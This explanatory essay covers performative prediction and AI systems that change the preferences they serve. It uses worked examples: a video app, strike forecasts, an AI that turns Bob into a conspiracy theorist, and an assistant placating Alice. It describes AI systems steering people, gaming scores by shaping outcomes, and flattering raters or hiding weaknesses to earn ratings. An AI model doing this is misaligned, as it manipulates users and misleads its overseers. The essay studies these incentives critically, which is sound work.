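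A prediction is performative when the deployed model changes the behaviour it predicts. A company that doesn't know how people will react can still make a prediction, see what they do and try again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when this succeeds.

Suppose a video app predicts how many minutes a day its users will spend on cooking videos, and promotes these videos more when the prediction is higher. Users watch an average of 10 minutes a day without promotion, and promotion adds half of the latest prediction. The company trains its first model on viewing without promotion, and each later model on viewing under the previous model.

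| Model | Predicted minutes | Minutes people then watch | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Second | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Third | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| After many rounds | 20 | 20 | 0 |

If qₖ is the prediction of model number k, then

qₖ₊₁ = 10 + 0.5 × qₖ.

The predictions settle at 20, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, which means that retraining it on the behaviour it produces gives the same model.

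They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

s < g / h.

Here s is the sensitivity, the most that behaviour can shift, on average per person, when the model changes by one unit. Training tries to minimise a penalty for errors, which curves upwards on either side of the best model, and g is the minimum curvature. The most that the slope of the penalty can change when either the data or the model changes by one unit is h. Each retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable model by at most s × h / g, so the model is sure to get closer if behaviour shifts little enough to keep this figure below 1. If the video app uses the squared error as its penalty, g and h are both 2 and s is 0.5, so the distance halves each time.

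Stronger reactions can prevent this. If people watched an extra 1.2 minutes for each predicted minute, the models would predict 10, then 22, then 36.4, and so on until people ran out of time. If they watched one minute less for each predicted minute, the predictions would alternate between 10 and 0. Something similar could happen with traffic forecasts, when drivers crowd onto a road because an app predicted it would be quiet.

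*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when people react strongly, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute. The paper uses online learning, in which an algorithm keeps updating its model as data arrive, and guarantees stability no matter how people react.

In the video example, the final model predicts perfectly, yet people watch twice as much as they would have without it. An engineer who looked only at the errors, which shrink from five minutes to zero, might conclude that the app had learned how much people like cooking. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, warns that a model that shapes its data this way can look like "just a great predictor".

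To measure its influence, the company could stop promoting cooking videos to a random group of users and see whether they return to watching 10 minutes. It could also set the prediction at 18 minutes for some users and 22 for others. The first group would then watch 19 minutes and the second 21. Because a four-minute difference in predictions produces a two-minute difference in viewing, the company could infer that each predicted minute adds half a minute. Extrapolating from that to a baseline of 10 minutes is riskier, because people may react differently to predictions far outside the tested range.

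### Accuracy by steering

Retraining alone made people watch more at this imaginary company, though nobody there intended it. But if a company judges a model by its errors after deployment, changing people's behaviour can become a way to reduce those errors. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or predicting current behaviour better, from steering, or moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

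A forecaster can get a better score by steering the outcome than by forecasting it correctly, as a version of a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. Suppose the chance that a strike goes ahead is 65 per cent plus a quarter of the amount by which a published forecast exceeds 50 per cent. A forecast of 70 per cent is correct, because it makes the chance exactly 70 per cent. A forecast of 80 per cent makes the chance only 72.5 per cent, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.205 compared with 0.210. The exaggerated forecast scores better because it makes the outcome more certain, and this outweighs the penalty for being 7.5 points too high.

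*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that when a forecast can influence the outcome it predicts, any scoring rule that normally rewards honest probabilities can reward an inaccurate forecast instead. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate once it has influenced the outcome.

Insisting on correct forecasts would prevent this exaggeration, but a correct forecast can still do harm. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that considers a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose that half of such borrowers default at the rate the bank charges for a predicted risk of 50 per cent, but only 5 per cent default at the lower rate it charges for a predicted risk of 5 per cent. Both predictions are correct once the bank acts on them. A bank that starts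 with the 50 per cent prediction will find that its records match it, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers.

Perdomo proves that forecasters who may choose at random between several models can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, even when people's reactions change abruptly as the prediction changes. But such predictions can be useless. Suppose an event happens whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and never otherwise. A forecaster who chooses at random between 49 and 50 per cent will see the event about half the time. The forecasts match this rate almost perfectly if the 49s and 50s are grouped together, but they give no useful indication of when the event will happen.

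### Changed acts and changed preferences

The same equation for viewing time applies to two explanations of the extra viewing. Users may simply watch whatever the app puts at the top of the screen, in which case only their behaviour has changed, or months of cooking videos may have turned them into keen cooks, which would be an induced preference change.

The basic theory of performative prediction fits the first case better. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, it assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same behaviour, whatever people experienced before. If users had come to love cooking, restoring the first model would not return their viewing to the earlier 15 minutes. Researchers have since extended the theory to reactions that depend on the past.

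As with self-policing under surveillance, the best evidence of a lasting change is what people do after the system has gone. If users drop back to 10 minutes as soon as the promotion stops, it changed only their behaviour. If they keep watching for 20, some change has lasted, but the cause could be a habit or a list of saved channels rather than a new taste. A different task, such as choosing between a cookery class and a cinema ticket, could help to tell these apart, as with the people who trained an AI in the ultimatum game.

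*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference as any conscious or unconscious mental process that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. This broad definition makes preference change easier to find, but it would count both one user's love of cooking and another's habit of opening the app automatically as preferences, even if the second user wishes they didn't open it.

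Changing what people do can also change what they prefer. In Franklin and colleagues' framework, behaviour and preferences influence each other, and both depend on people's abilities and surroundings. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when they had no strong preference already. An app that only makes some videos easier to reach might therefore change its users' tastes by changing what they watch.

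The same paper cites two large experiments on Facebook as evidence of how platforms affect people. One altered the posts that 689,003 users saw, which shifted the emotions they expressed. This is weak evidence of preference change, because people may match the tone of what they have just read without wanting anything different. In the other, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. This is closer to the right test, because it measured people's attitudes after removing the system. But it removed the whole service, including messages from friends, so it can't isolate the effect of the software that chose what they saw.

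Designers can also deliberately change people to fit a preference model. Suppose a learning method assumes that raters compare two robot journeys by the points each robot collected, but people naturally give credit for sensible decisions that had unlucky results. The designers could change the method or teach the raters to count points. Researchers could test this training by giving all the raters the same goals, training a random half, and checking which group's choices let the method infer those goals more accurately.

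Such training can change how raters express what they want from the robot without changing what they want. But a better fit between the model and their choices does not prove that the training was harmless. If the model does not account for rudeness, training raters to overlook rudeness will also improve the fit. The designers would need to check the result against something they had not trained, such as whether the raters would be happy to use the robot that learned from them.

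### Which version of a person to serve

A system that plans ahead may earn more reward by changing a person than by serving them as they are. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts over time. At each step, the system's action and the current state of the world determine the probabilities of the next state, and a fixed reward function scores the result.

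Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state to the model, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state as well. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times. If no course of action is best under every reward function, the model alone can't determine what the system should do.

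In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would initially score this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores seeing more at +100. If the AI stops showing them, he goes back to his old self. Over ten steps, an AI that always shows him conspiracy theories gets −100 once and +100 nine times, a total of 800. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that moment, this is the best strategy for any AI that plans more than two steps ahead.

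They also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which the change is permanent. If the person's average reward is even slightly higher after the change than it could be otherwise, a system that plans far enough ahead will do best by making the change.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for choosing whose preferences count. The table gives five of them.

| Preferences that count | Argument for the standard | Cost |
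|---|---|---|
| Current, at each moment | The person at that moment lives with the result | Rewards changing people into someone easier to please |
| Final | People often judge best in hindsight | Permits anything the person ends up approving of |
| Initial | Should remove the reward for changing preferences | Can hold people to wishes they have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves room for natural development | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
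| Those of every version the person could become | No version is worse off than if the system did nothing | May permit only doing nothing |

The initial standard can fail even though it looks safest. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him that way and push him back if he starts to change his mind. Regular retraining may not help, because he will ask for more of the same each time.

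An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the other failure. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that follows his initial preferences will encourage him until he becomes one. He then finds that he hates it, but the AI goes on encouraging him, because only his original ambition counts.

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods implicitly adopt some of these standards. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time resembles the current standard, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot training resembles the final standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and a model can get a good rating by flattering them or hiding a weakness in its answer.

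Planning over a shorter period removes only some of these rewards. A system that plans one step ahead will always choose clickbait, because clickbait gets clicks immediately and the service loses its users' trust only later. Planning further ahead can let the system learn to avoid it.

The examples are deliberately simple, and their numbers are invented. They show which behaviour an objective would reward, but not whether existing systems have learned to change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues say that clickbait and flattering chatbots are consistent with their analysis. But both can work on people whose preferences stay the same, so they are better evidence of systems exploiting people's reactions than of systems changing what people want.

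More fundamentally, the numbers don't show whether the influence is bad. Suppose the AI gives a child piano lessons, which the child scores at −100 before learning to love them. The calculation is the same as Bob's, but many people would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that choosing a standard requires a moral judgement about which influences are acceptable, and that no formula can supply it.

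### What would make influence legitimate

One reply comes from *Constructive Alignment*, which argues that people form all their preferences through experience, tools and other people, and even through the questions researchers ask them. On this view, there are no untouched preferences for an AI to protect, and influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself. Carroll and colleagues agree that influence can be the purpose of a system, as with a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

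This is a good argument against demanding that AI have no influence, but it doesn't excuse what happened to Bob. Children's beliefs come from other people too, and it is still wrong to lie to children. An AI system may also influence people differently from a friend or a teacher. It can try thousands of approaches on millions of people and keep whichever raises a company's income, without anyone having decided that the resulting preferences are good.

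Franklin and colleagues separate permissible change from manipulation using two further kinds of preference. The first is a preference about what to want, such as a smoker's wish to stop craving cigarettes. The second is a preference about how one's wants change. Someone might be glad to acquire a taste for vegetables through cooking lessons, but object to acquiring it through hidden messages. Franklin and colleagues cite an argument that hidden methods damage people's autonomy because they can't understand why they have the resulting preference.

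One practical test is to tell people how a system influenced them and ask whether they mind. But an influence that changes what people want may also change whether they mind the method, so the company should ask them beforehand as well.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes five limits on a system's influence. The system should avoid setting people's short-term wants against their deeper values. People should endorse the overall course of change when they look back on it. The system should limit how much and how fast it changes their preferences relative to a chosen baseline, and it should not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate. When it is unsure what people want, it should keep their options open.

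Bob approves of the change once he has become a conspiracy theorist, so requiring his endorsement does not protect him. The limit on false beliefs does protect him, and it also distinguishes his case from that of the child at the piano, who has learned nothing false. Whether a change exceeds the size limit depends heavily on the baseline. Watching for 20 minutes is a large change from the original 10, but a tiny one from the 19.9 minutes that people watched under an earlier model. A company that compares each model only with the previous one could therefore double people's viewing without breaking a monthly limit on the size of changes.

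The paper leaves the baselines and limits for others to choose. It also acknowledges that how people would have developed without the system is a poor standard of comparison when their existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

A system's influence has the strongest claim to legitimacy when people agree to it in advance, know how it works, get accurate information, can stop it, and still approve of it after some time away from the system. Neither advance agreement nor later approval is enough on its own, because nobody can fully know beforehand what having a different taste will be like, and successful manipulation also produces approval. Companies that profit from a change should need stronger evidence of both, since they have a reason to accept weak evidence.

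Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Always obeying the first request would bind her to an old decision, but the request is useless if she can cancel it at any moment. When she makes the first request, the assistant could ask how she would like to be able to cancel it, for instance by repeating the cancellation the next day. It should not soothe her worries about her health to make her easier to satisfy, as the AI in the original example learns to do.

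The video company could let users set their own limit on cooking videos and offer them a month without promotion. If users then chose to turn promotion back on, that would be better evidence of approval than another month of viewing. But people return to things they wish they could give up, so the company should also ask users during the break whether they are glad to have the habit.
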